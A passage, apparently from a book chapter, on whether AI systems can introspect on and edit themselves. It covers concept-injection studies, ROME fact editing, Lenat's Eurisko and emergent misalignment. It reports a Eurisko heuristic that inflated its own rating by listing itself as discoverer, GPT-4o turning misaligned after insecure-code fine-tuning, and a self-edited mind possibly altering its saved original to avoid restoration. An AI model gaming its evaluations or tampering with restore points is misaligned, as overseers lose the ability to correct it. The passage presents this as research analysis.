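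Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicting beliefs. A model might know that the capital of France is Paris but read a text claiming that it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each belief figured in the activations, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the strength of the belief it already held. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The gaps were smaller in the other comparisons, but the best classifier at least matched the model in each. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties, such as how common a name is, account for this.

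### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the problem by inserting the concept to be reported directly into the model's activations, so the text contained no hint of it. He calls this method concept injection.

To inject the concept of bread, he first records a model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average of its activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents bread. He then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he multiplies the list by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer. (A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running set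 of activations.)

A response counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injected thought before mentioning that concept. Without the ordering requirement, a model could pass by noticing what it had just written. In one trial with a late injection, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, noticed that this was odd, and changed its answer.

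Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine models, which suggests that introspection may improve with general ability, but more capable models weren't consistently better among the other seven.

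In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections produced what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the model became absorbed in the concept or wrote nonsense. One model injected with "vegetables" said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the successes. The first was that an injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to anything, but injections did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The second was that the model might claim to detect a thought because this gave it an excuse to talk about the concept. When Lindsey let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

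A self-monitoring mind would also have to notice problems without a prompt. Lindsey therefore asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's reply to an unrelated sentence with a word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model was apparently checking its earlier activations, a form of access to its own past states. But like the shoppers,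 it also explained a choice it had never made.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With garbled and off-topic responses excluded, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 32%. Neither model ever named the right concept on more than 14% of trials.

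Both models were correct on every control trial, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model that raised false alarms 5% of the time would have about a one in five chance of raising none in 30 trials. Lindsey's 100 control trials are stronger evidence, though they can't rule out a rate of 2% or 3%.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong answer, at 21%. Wrong answers tended to be common, pleasant and concrete, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. Someone who feels ill after a party might similarly blame the prawns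 because people usually blame prawns.

Even if the models don't know what the injected thought is about, they may name it given enough words, because the injection makes them more likely to talk about the concept. Several results support this. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it almost as often but named the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later half of the network. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a response on average, while right ones could take more than 40. When the researchers made the model say the concept's name before the question, it became much better at identifying the injected concept but only slightly better at detecting the injection.

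They also found that at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. The other model's state couldn't have affected the answer, so at these layers the injection was probably just making Qwen more likely to say yes. Even at one of the more convincing settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so a bias toward yes doesn't explain all of those reports, but it does make any single detection rate hard to interpret.

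Singh and colleagues argue that even when a model really detects something, it might be detecting that its state is unusual rather than that a concept was injected. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual exactly when there is an injection, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model is responding to. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept. This puts the model in an unusual state without the experimenter editing its activations.

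Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed Lindsey's original test, with few false alarms and a reasonable detection rate, but they also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. When the models could also answer that the text had influenced them, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" whatever had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely passed the original test but failed the version with the added option.

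A model could fail this test and still be introspecting. Someone may know that they feel anxious without knowing whether the cause is work or coffee. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor could likewise represent its states without knowing where they came from. They also think researchers could probably train models to tell the two conditions apart. But they object that passing the original test doesn't show that a model is tracking its own activations, since a general sensitivity to anything odd would produce the same results.

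### Inside the detector

Researchers can look inside a neural network to see which process produced an explanation, which they can't do with a shopper. Macar, Yang and colleagues did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), mainly with Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google.

They found two groups of features that work one after the other. "Gate" features push the model towards answering no, and they are most active when nothing unusual has happened. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and weaken the gates. The model reports an injected thought when the evidence carriers have weakened the gates enough. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the most important gates to their undisturbed values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on mostly different mechanisms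 in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found from behaviour alone.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from training unrelated to introspection. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues examined another model, OLMo, at several stages of development. It learned to tell the difference only when its developers trained it to prefer the better of two answers. The effect didn't depend on the subject of the answers. The researchers don't know why this training produces the circuit.

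Training can also hide the ability, because many chat models learn to deny that they have thoughts or feelings. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one fixed, learned vector to the activations instead raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts the researchers hadn't used in training, with no false alarms. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

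This circuit is more complicated than a rule with a single threshold, and Macar and colleagues show that no single direction in the activations accounts for it. But even with hundreds of thousands of sensors, it is still an alarm, and nothing in it requires the model to represent its own thought as a thought. The researchers themselves say that it is hard to distinguish simulated introspection from real introspection, or even to define the difference.

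Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that a model can't solve just by sensing that something is odd. The model reads ten labelled words, and the experimenter injects a concept at one of them or at none. The model must name the right word or answer "none". The text is the same every time, and the researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't learn anything from what it has already written. A guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

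| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the labels made a large difference. With shuffled digits as labels, LLaMA answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection, so it usually reported an injection that hadn't happened. The researchers also used only concepts that had worked well in an earlier round, so the averages describe what the models can do in good conditions.

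Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle of the network affect whether the model names any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. To separate the two roles, the researchers took a run with no injection and replaced the outputs of both groups of heads. They gave the gate heads the outputs those heads would have had after an injection at one word, and did the same for the router heads with a different word. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3% to 5%.

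They reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an internal change does count as introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't come from reading one's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "introspection". But it also matters what else a model that passes the test can do, and a third study gives a reason to expect that it can do little else.

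Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a similar task, in which the experimenter disturbs the model's activations on one of nine sentences and the model has to say which one. They tested OLMo 3 32B at several points in its training. At each point, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to find the disturbed sentence. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, about 11%. At the end of the first main phase of development, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

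The probe located the disturbance 37% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, more than three times the chance rate. Evidently, a disturbance leaves a trace just because of how the network passes activations along, and training teaches the model to report it. Detecting this trace is much easier than explaining a chain of reasoning, and a model that can do it may not be able to identify what caused the disturbance.

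Rubin and colleagues don't claim that their results rule out introspection. The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe does, and the results were sensitive to the details of the experiment. When they injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the fully pretrained model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### What a self-designer could do with these reports

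Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to perceive and deliberately change its own concept formation, attention and memory. Aisa, his imaginary AI, could recognise its own heuristics during its ordinary work. The experiments so far mostly show that a language model can sometimes notice a disturbance that a researcher has added, usually when told to look for one.

Attention shows a large gap between what a model reports and the processing behind the report. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, moving the router heads' attention to a different word often made the model answer with that word instead. The report therefore depends on attention, but it describes only a word. The researchers found the router heads and the 32 gate heads by changing the outputs of many heads and measuring the effects, not by asking the model. The gate heads make up only about 3% of the heads in Qwen3-4B.

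Memory is a more promising case. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models can estimate fairly well how likely their own answers are to be correct, and that models can be trained to predict whether they know an answer. This is useful because a model that recognises it doesn't know something can look it up. But Lindsey describes an earlier study in which the mechanism for recognising whether a model knows about a person or place appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves the facts. Such a model could judge that it knows about someone because the name is familiar, without checking what it has stored, much as people often judge their own memories.

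For self-redesign, a false explanation could be worse than none. A shopper who wanted to make better choices, and wrongly believed they had chosen the last item for its fabric rather than its position, would look more closely at the fabric and go on choosing whatever was on the right. A model that detected a fault in its processing and wrongly attributed it to "apple" would change the wrong thing. Unreliable fault detection is still useful if the mind treats it as a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify what to repair.

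Training can make the reports better. Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned models to detect injected concepts, and the best result was 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct identification on new concepts, with no false alarms. The fine-tuning also made the models worse at refusing harmful requests, which a self-modifying mind might not have wanted. This kind of training works because researchers know which concept they injected and can mark the model's reports right or wrong. Nobody knows the correct description of how a model forms a new concept, so training a model to describe that process might only make its descriptions sound more convincing. According to Tang and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, accurate reports can also mislead, because a model may learn to report a signal by relying on something else that usually goes with it, though training with direct interventions makes this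 less likely.

A digital mind's scaffold could also run a probe on its activations and pass the reading back to it as text. Brains mostly lack this option, although a neurofeedback display gives a person something similar without exact access to every neuron's activity. Early in its training, OLMo would have answered almost perfectly if someone had given it the probe's output. Such feedback comes close to the "self-observation" on Yudkowsky's 2001 list. It would also make privileged access unimportant, since an outsider with the same activations could get the same reading. But someone would first have to train the probe, which was possible for OLMo only because the experimenters already knew which sentence they had disturbed.

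## Making a chosen change, and what else it changes

A digital mind that has found a fault in its own processing still has to correct it without damaging something else. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built two programs that changed their own contents. He found that their success depended heavily on the notation those contents were written in.

### Short functions and long rules

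Lenat's AM (1976) searched for new mathematical concepts, starting from elementary ideas about sets. It defined each concept with a short function in the programming language Lisp. The function for "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set too. AM could replace "Set" with "List" in this function to get one that accepts lists of lists. It then treated the result as a new concept, looked for examples, and made conjectures about it. In this way AM arrived at the prime numbers, after finding that some numbers could be factorised only as a pair.

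AM used heuristics to choose its changes, but the changes were mechanical edits to code. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that these edits worked because Lisp is so close to mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. He writes that this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes stopped producing useful concepts.

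Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to improve the heuristics as well. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that it became known for winning a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller. But Lenat's early attempts to change heuristics the way AM had changed concepts gave terrible results. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, many of them more than a page of Lisp, and changing a word somewhere in a page of code rarely gives a different sensible rule.

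Lenat solved this by changing the notation. For example, many heuristics ended by printing something, so he gave heuristics a separate "slot" for what to print at the end and removed those commands from the "then" part. After many such changes, the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and the same mechanical edits again produced a high proportion of useful rules. Eurisko also learned to propose slots, and on average it needed a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries "really resides", since so much of it seemed to come from the notation.

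A notation that suits current changes may not suit later ones. Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program stalls unless it can use its new concepts to make further ones. One of AM's heuristics turned collections of the same size into identical lists of tokens, which Lenat named "Numbers". This was AM's most important step, but the heuristic could do nothing with the structureless tokens it produced, and AM used it only once.

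Lenat stored the control procedure of his program Eurisko in the same form as its other knowledge so that Eurisko could read and rewrite it, but its attempts to do so always caused bugs, which he blamed partly on its limited knowledge of programming. Changes to heuristics could also go wrong in ways he hadn't expected. One new heuristic soon earned nearly the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics had access to all of the code and could have changed any safeguard, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it.

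### Editing one fact in a network

Nobody designed the weights of a trained network to be easy to edit. To edit a network, a researcher first needs a description of what some of its weights do that is simple enough to suggest a change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found such a description for weights involved in recalling simple facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

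They started by looking for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again after adding enough random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" to make a wrong answer likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one of the original activations. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation probably carried the fact. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in particular to the feed-forward part of each layer. That part processes each token separately, after attention has combined information from several tokens.

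Meng and colleagues then treated one of the weight matrices in a feed-forward part as a memory. The matrix *W* receives a list of numbers *k*, the "key", which represents the subject, and multiplies it to produce a "value" *v*, which represents what the network recalls about that subject. To store a new fact, their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces *W* with

*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

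*k* is the key for the subject and *v* is the value the editor wants it to produce. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row. The matrix *C*, computed from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the change affects them as little as possible.

In a small example, each key and value has two numbers, and *W* and *C* are both the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to give the value (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so the formula gives Λ = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 1 = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to *W* gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1). The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the key (0.8, 0.6),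 which used to give (0.8, 0.6), now gives (0, 1.4).

The formula guarantees the chosen change and minimizes the total disturbance to the sampled keys, but it may still affect any key that overlaps with the edited one. If (0.8, 0.6) represented a different landmark, the model might now be wrong about that landmark too. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to avoid overlap.

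Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 7,500 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They measured how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, how often it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and how often it kept the correct answer for similar, unedited subjects. The limited version of fine-tuning penalises large changes to the weights.

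| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Correct about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the statement | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the statement but also damaged its knowledge of similar subjects. The limited version did less damage but often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems, which is good evidence that describing the matrix as a memory is at least partly accurate.

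The edits were still strange by human standards. After the Curie edit, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a plausible guess for a medical researcher but not part of the requested change. Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how networks store facts, and did not test it on logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

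### Consequences the network doesn't draw

Someone who learns that a friend has moved from Leeds to Paris will usually conclude that the friend now lives in France. Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited models can make such inferences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They collected 4,000 edits, half of them recent facts and half false ones, and wrote questions about which other facts should change and which should stay the same. For example, if an edit gives Bob a new sister, Bob's mother should now be the sister's mother too.

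The test was fairly generous, since it included only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model had already known. Three editing methods, including ROME, still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across the models. The models nearly always recognised the edited subject under another name, but had much more trouble with the logical consequences of an edit. In one model, ROME's accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for famous ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a famous subject. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports later research finding that performance also falls as the number of steps between the question and the edited fact grows.

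In at least 68% of the failed inferences that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave a wrong answer different from its old one or declined to answer. For a mind editing itself, this is worse than an edit with no wider effect, because the mind can't rely on its other beliefs having either been updated or stayed the same.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-weight version of the language model LLaMA. The network evidently reasoned better from a fact in its prompt than from one written into its weights. A digital mind that wanted to correct a belief could therefore do well to keep a note of the correction in its scaffold.

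### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a network stores a fact tells an editor where to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information about it each layer contained, then edited the fact with ROME at various layers and measured the success of each edit.

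The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing found more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing often suggested that the network stored a fact in layers that ROME did not edit, yet ROME could still change the fact.

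Part of the explanation is that ROME succeeded almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the location of a fact to explain. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. But every layer adds to the same running set of activations, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override what the others contribute, whichever layer the original fact came from.

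Hase and colleagues then tried changing the editing task so that it matched causal tracing more closely. In one version the tracing results somewhat predicted editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the results to choose a layer. They concluded that understanding how a model works may not always show how best to change it. So a digital mind could have accurate introspective access to where it keeps a belief and still have to find out by experiment where to edit it. The 2002 argument did not separate these two kinds of knowledge.

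### Ten thousand edits

A mind that keeps improving itself will make many changes, and later changes can undo earlier ones. In the two-number example, the edit changed the output for the key (0.8, 0.6) from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). If the editor uses the same formula to restore the old output, the matrix becomes one with rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.36, 0.52). But the key (1, 0) now gives (0.64, 0.36), so the repair has undone much of the original edit.

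The editor could instead go back to the original matrix and solve for both requirements together. The matrix with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33) satisfies both, apart from rounding. But the key (0, 1), which neither of the separate edits targeted, now gives (1.33, −0.33) instead of (0, 1). The editor can't avoid this change, because in two dimensions the two requirements determine the whole matrix.

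Researchers have found a similar difference in real models. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), they applied 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Leading methods that made the edits one after another did much worse than the same kind of editing done as a single batch, which remained effective even at 10,000 edits. They describe two kinds of damage from repeated editing: the model forgets earlier edits, and its general abilities decline, sometimes so badly that researchers call it model collapse. (This isn't the model collapse that comes from training models on other models' output.)

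The trouble can start much earlier when a model must use the edited facts, not just repeat them. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models followed instructions after 5, 10, 20 and 40 edits in a row. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the paper's own method beat the alternatives for up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but scored 59.2% at 40. On a similar-sized Qwen model it still led at 40 edits, with 64.9%. According to the paper, longer runs will need methods designed for them.

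Another approach is to give the model edited facts when it needs them instead of writing every new fact into the weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) presents one such system, LightEdit, which selects the edited facts relevant to each question. This resembles the "Imagine that…" prompt, with a search step added so that the prompt doesn't have to include every correction.

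By 2026, researchers could reliably change single facts in models of modest size, and large batches of facts if they made all the changes together. But the edited model did not reliably draw the consequences of a change, and a long series of separate edits could damage it. Facts like "the Space Needle is in Seattle" are also about the simplest thing a mind could want to change. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite the way it formed concepts, and nobody has shown that a formula like ROME's could do that.

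### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning doesn't require finding the right place to edit. It can change skills and manners as well as facts, and companies use it to turn raw language models into products. But the training examples specify only how the model should behave on similar inputs, and many different changes to the weights would produce that behavior.

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were harmful or malicious, for example that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of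 the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

Researchers found that training a model on insecure code also changed its opinions about humanity, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When they trained another copy on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared. The first model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give users bad code, and applied it well beyond code. A person choosing the examples might have foreseen that the model would write worse programs, but probably not that its opinions about humanity would change.

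The change to the weights can be small. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small "adapter", an extra matrix that the network adds to them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced emergent misalignment in many kinds of model, and even with a single rank-one adapter. Such an adapter is one column multiplied by one row, the same form as a ROME edit. Two changes of the same form can therefore differ greatly in how much of the model's behavior they affect, and an editor can't predict this from how simple a change looks.

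The measured rate of the effect depends partly on how researchers count it. Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifted the measured rate for the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish a malicious model from one that has merely become worse at answering. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful fine-tuning with a similar harmless one, and measures general ability and coherence alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour.

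Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training generalises so broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider change, and found no strong examples. They did find that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is promising for editing minds safely, because some side effects might be predictable. But an editor would have little reason to test a programming assistant with questions about ruling the world, and the method requires choosing the right questions in advance.

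### Steering

An editor can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights, as Lindsey did with "bread". A direction for honesty might be the average activation on honest answers minus the average on dishonest ones. If an activation is (3, 1) and the honesty direction is (0, 1), adding twice the direction gives (3, 3).

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers tried to reverse emergent misalignment with steering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. They then steered it towards honesty using a direction found in the original model. Two versions of the method cut the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

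The steering was far more effective on honesty itself. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%. The intervention therefore pushed honesty well past its original level while repairing only about half of the wider problem. But the honesty direction from the original model still worked after the fine-tuning, so a mind that had changed might be able to keep using some of the controls it had found beforehand.

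Steering is imprecise because it applies the same push whatever the model is doing, and Lindsey's strongest injections did more harm than good. A direction can also affect more than the behavior it is named for, as the refusal direction in Gemma did. But steering has a clear advantage over editing the weights, because it stops as soon as someone stops adding the numbers.

### How people change brains

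People change their brains mainly by learning, and at its best learning works better than any method described so far. A single sentence can give someone a new belief without anyone having to find where in the brain to make the change. The person will usually draw at least the obvious conclusions without damaging what they know about other things.

People are worse at revising what they already believe. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had volunteers read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said cans of paint and gas cylinders had been in a storeroom, and a later one said the storeroom had been empty. Many volunteers remembered the correction but still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire. Cohen and colleagues found a similar failure in edited networks, where putting a new fact in place didn't update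 the other facts that follow from it.

Learning also gives people little choice about what they change. Nobody can decide to forget a memory or stop enjoying cigarettes, and a skill may take years of practice. Drugs can make some changes that learning can't, but they act wherever the brain has the right receptors. Dopamine agonists, for example, imitate the chemical messenger dopamine and relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. In a 2010 survey of more than 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in about 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of those who weren't. The treatment had apparently changed what some patients wanted as well as how they moved, a side effect similar to that of the fine-tuning on insecure code.

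Electrical stimulation is more precise. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant a thin wire that delivers pulses to a chosen structure. This can greatly reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, although it may also affect speech or mood. If the side effects are too bad, doctors can adjust the pulses from outside the body or switch the device off, much as a researcher can stop steering a model. But the pulses still affect every cell close to the wire, and implanting it carries risks.

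Surgery that removes brain tissue can't be undone. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison permanently lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events. Scoville had chosen where to cut, but researchers learned what the tissue was for from the results of the operation.

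The closest biological equivalent to editing a single fact is an experiment on mice. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on with light through an implanted fibre. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues used this technique to create a false memory. They labelled the cells in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it explored one box, then reactivated them in a different box while giving the mouse mild electric shocks. Afterwards the mouse froze in fear in the first box, where it had never been shocked.

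This experiment changed a particular association without a complete wiring diagram, because the researchers could label the relevant cells as the mouse used them. So some chosen changes to a brain are possible. But the method required altering the mouse's genes and putting a fibre into its brain, and nobody uses it to edit human memories.

### Measuring, undoing and starting again

Software makes it much easier to find out what a change has done. An editor can compare two files of weights and list every number that differs, or run both versions on the same inputs and compare every activation. Rounding on parallel hardware and the random choice of words can also make runs differ, but the editor can control both. Neuroscientists can't make such complete comparisons in a living brain, which keeps changing while they study it.

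Even an exact list of differences doesn't explain their effects. The comparison for a fine-tuned model may show billions of tiny changes, and for a rank-one adapter it shows one column and one row. In either case, somebody would have to run the model on the right question to discover that its answers now include the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

Software also makes it possible to undo a change completely, though not always by subtracting what was added. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 1 to a weight of 0.001 gives 1.00, and subtracting 1 then leaves 0. A long series of edits adds another problem, because each edit depended on the weights that the previous ones had left. Someone who later found that the 37th of 10,000 edits was wrong couldn't remove it without affecting the others.

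A saved copy of the original solves both problems. The editor can restore it exactly, or keep it with a list of all the changes, correct the list, and apply it to the original as a batch, which is the method that still worked at 10,000 edits. Brains can't be restored from a copy, so Scoville could not undo the surgery that damaged Molaison's memory. This seems a bigger difference between digital minds and brains than any difference in how precisely people can target a change.

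Restoring the original also removes whatever the mind has learned since. Somebody also has to decide to restore it, and a mind whose goals or judgement have been changed might see nothing to correct. If it has access to all of its own files, it could alter the saved copy as well. Lenat had a smaller version of this problem with Eurisko, whose heuristics could modify any safeguard he wrote. As in that case, the original and the program that restores it would have to be kept where the edited mind couldn't change them.

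## Improving by trial without understanding

Someone with a saved copy of a mind and a good test can improve the mind without understanding how it works, by altering many copies, keeping the best and repeating. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described this procedure for emulated brains four years before Bostrom made his similar point about editability.

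In Shulman's first example, education, an experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as a template for the next "generation". Deleting the rest would free the computers for another round. The experimenter could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Some of the successful alterations would work only on copies of the same person, while others would also work on unrelated emulations.

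One objection is that the copies would be people, or would at least behave like people. Shulman thought that some would accept deletion because they saw a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves, or because they cared more about a cause than their own survival. He argued that in a competitive market, groups of such emulations, which he called superorganisms, would drive out those that refused. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

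Like emulations, trained neural networks are easy to copy and alter for anyone with the files, but few people can say what any part of them does. Back-propagation can improve networks faster than random alteration. Testing a change to each weight of a billion-weight network separately would take a billion tests, whereas back-propagation works out a useful direction for every weight at once, using a few times as much computation as running the network. But it needs a measure of error that changes smoothly as the weights change. Error doesn't change smoothly with choices such as how to arrange the layers, which data to use or what tools to give the model, so developers have to try the options and compare.

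### The price of a reliable test

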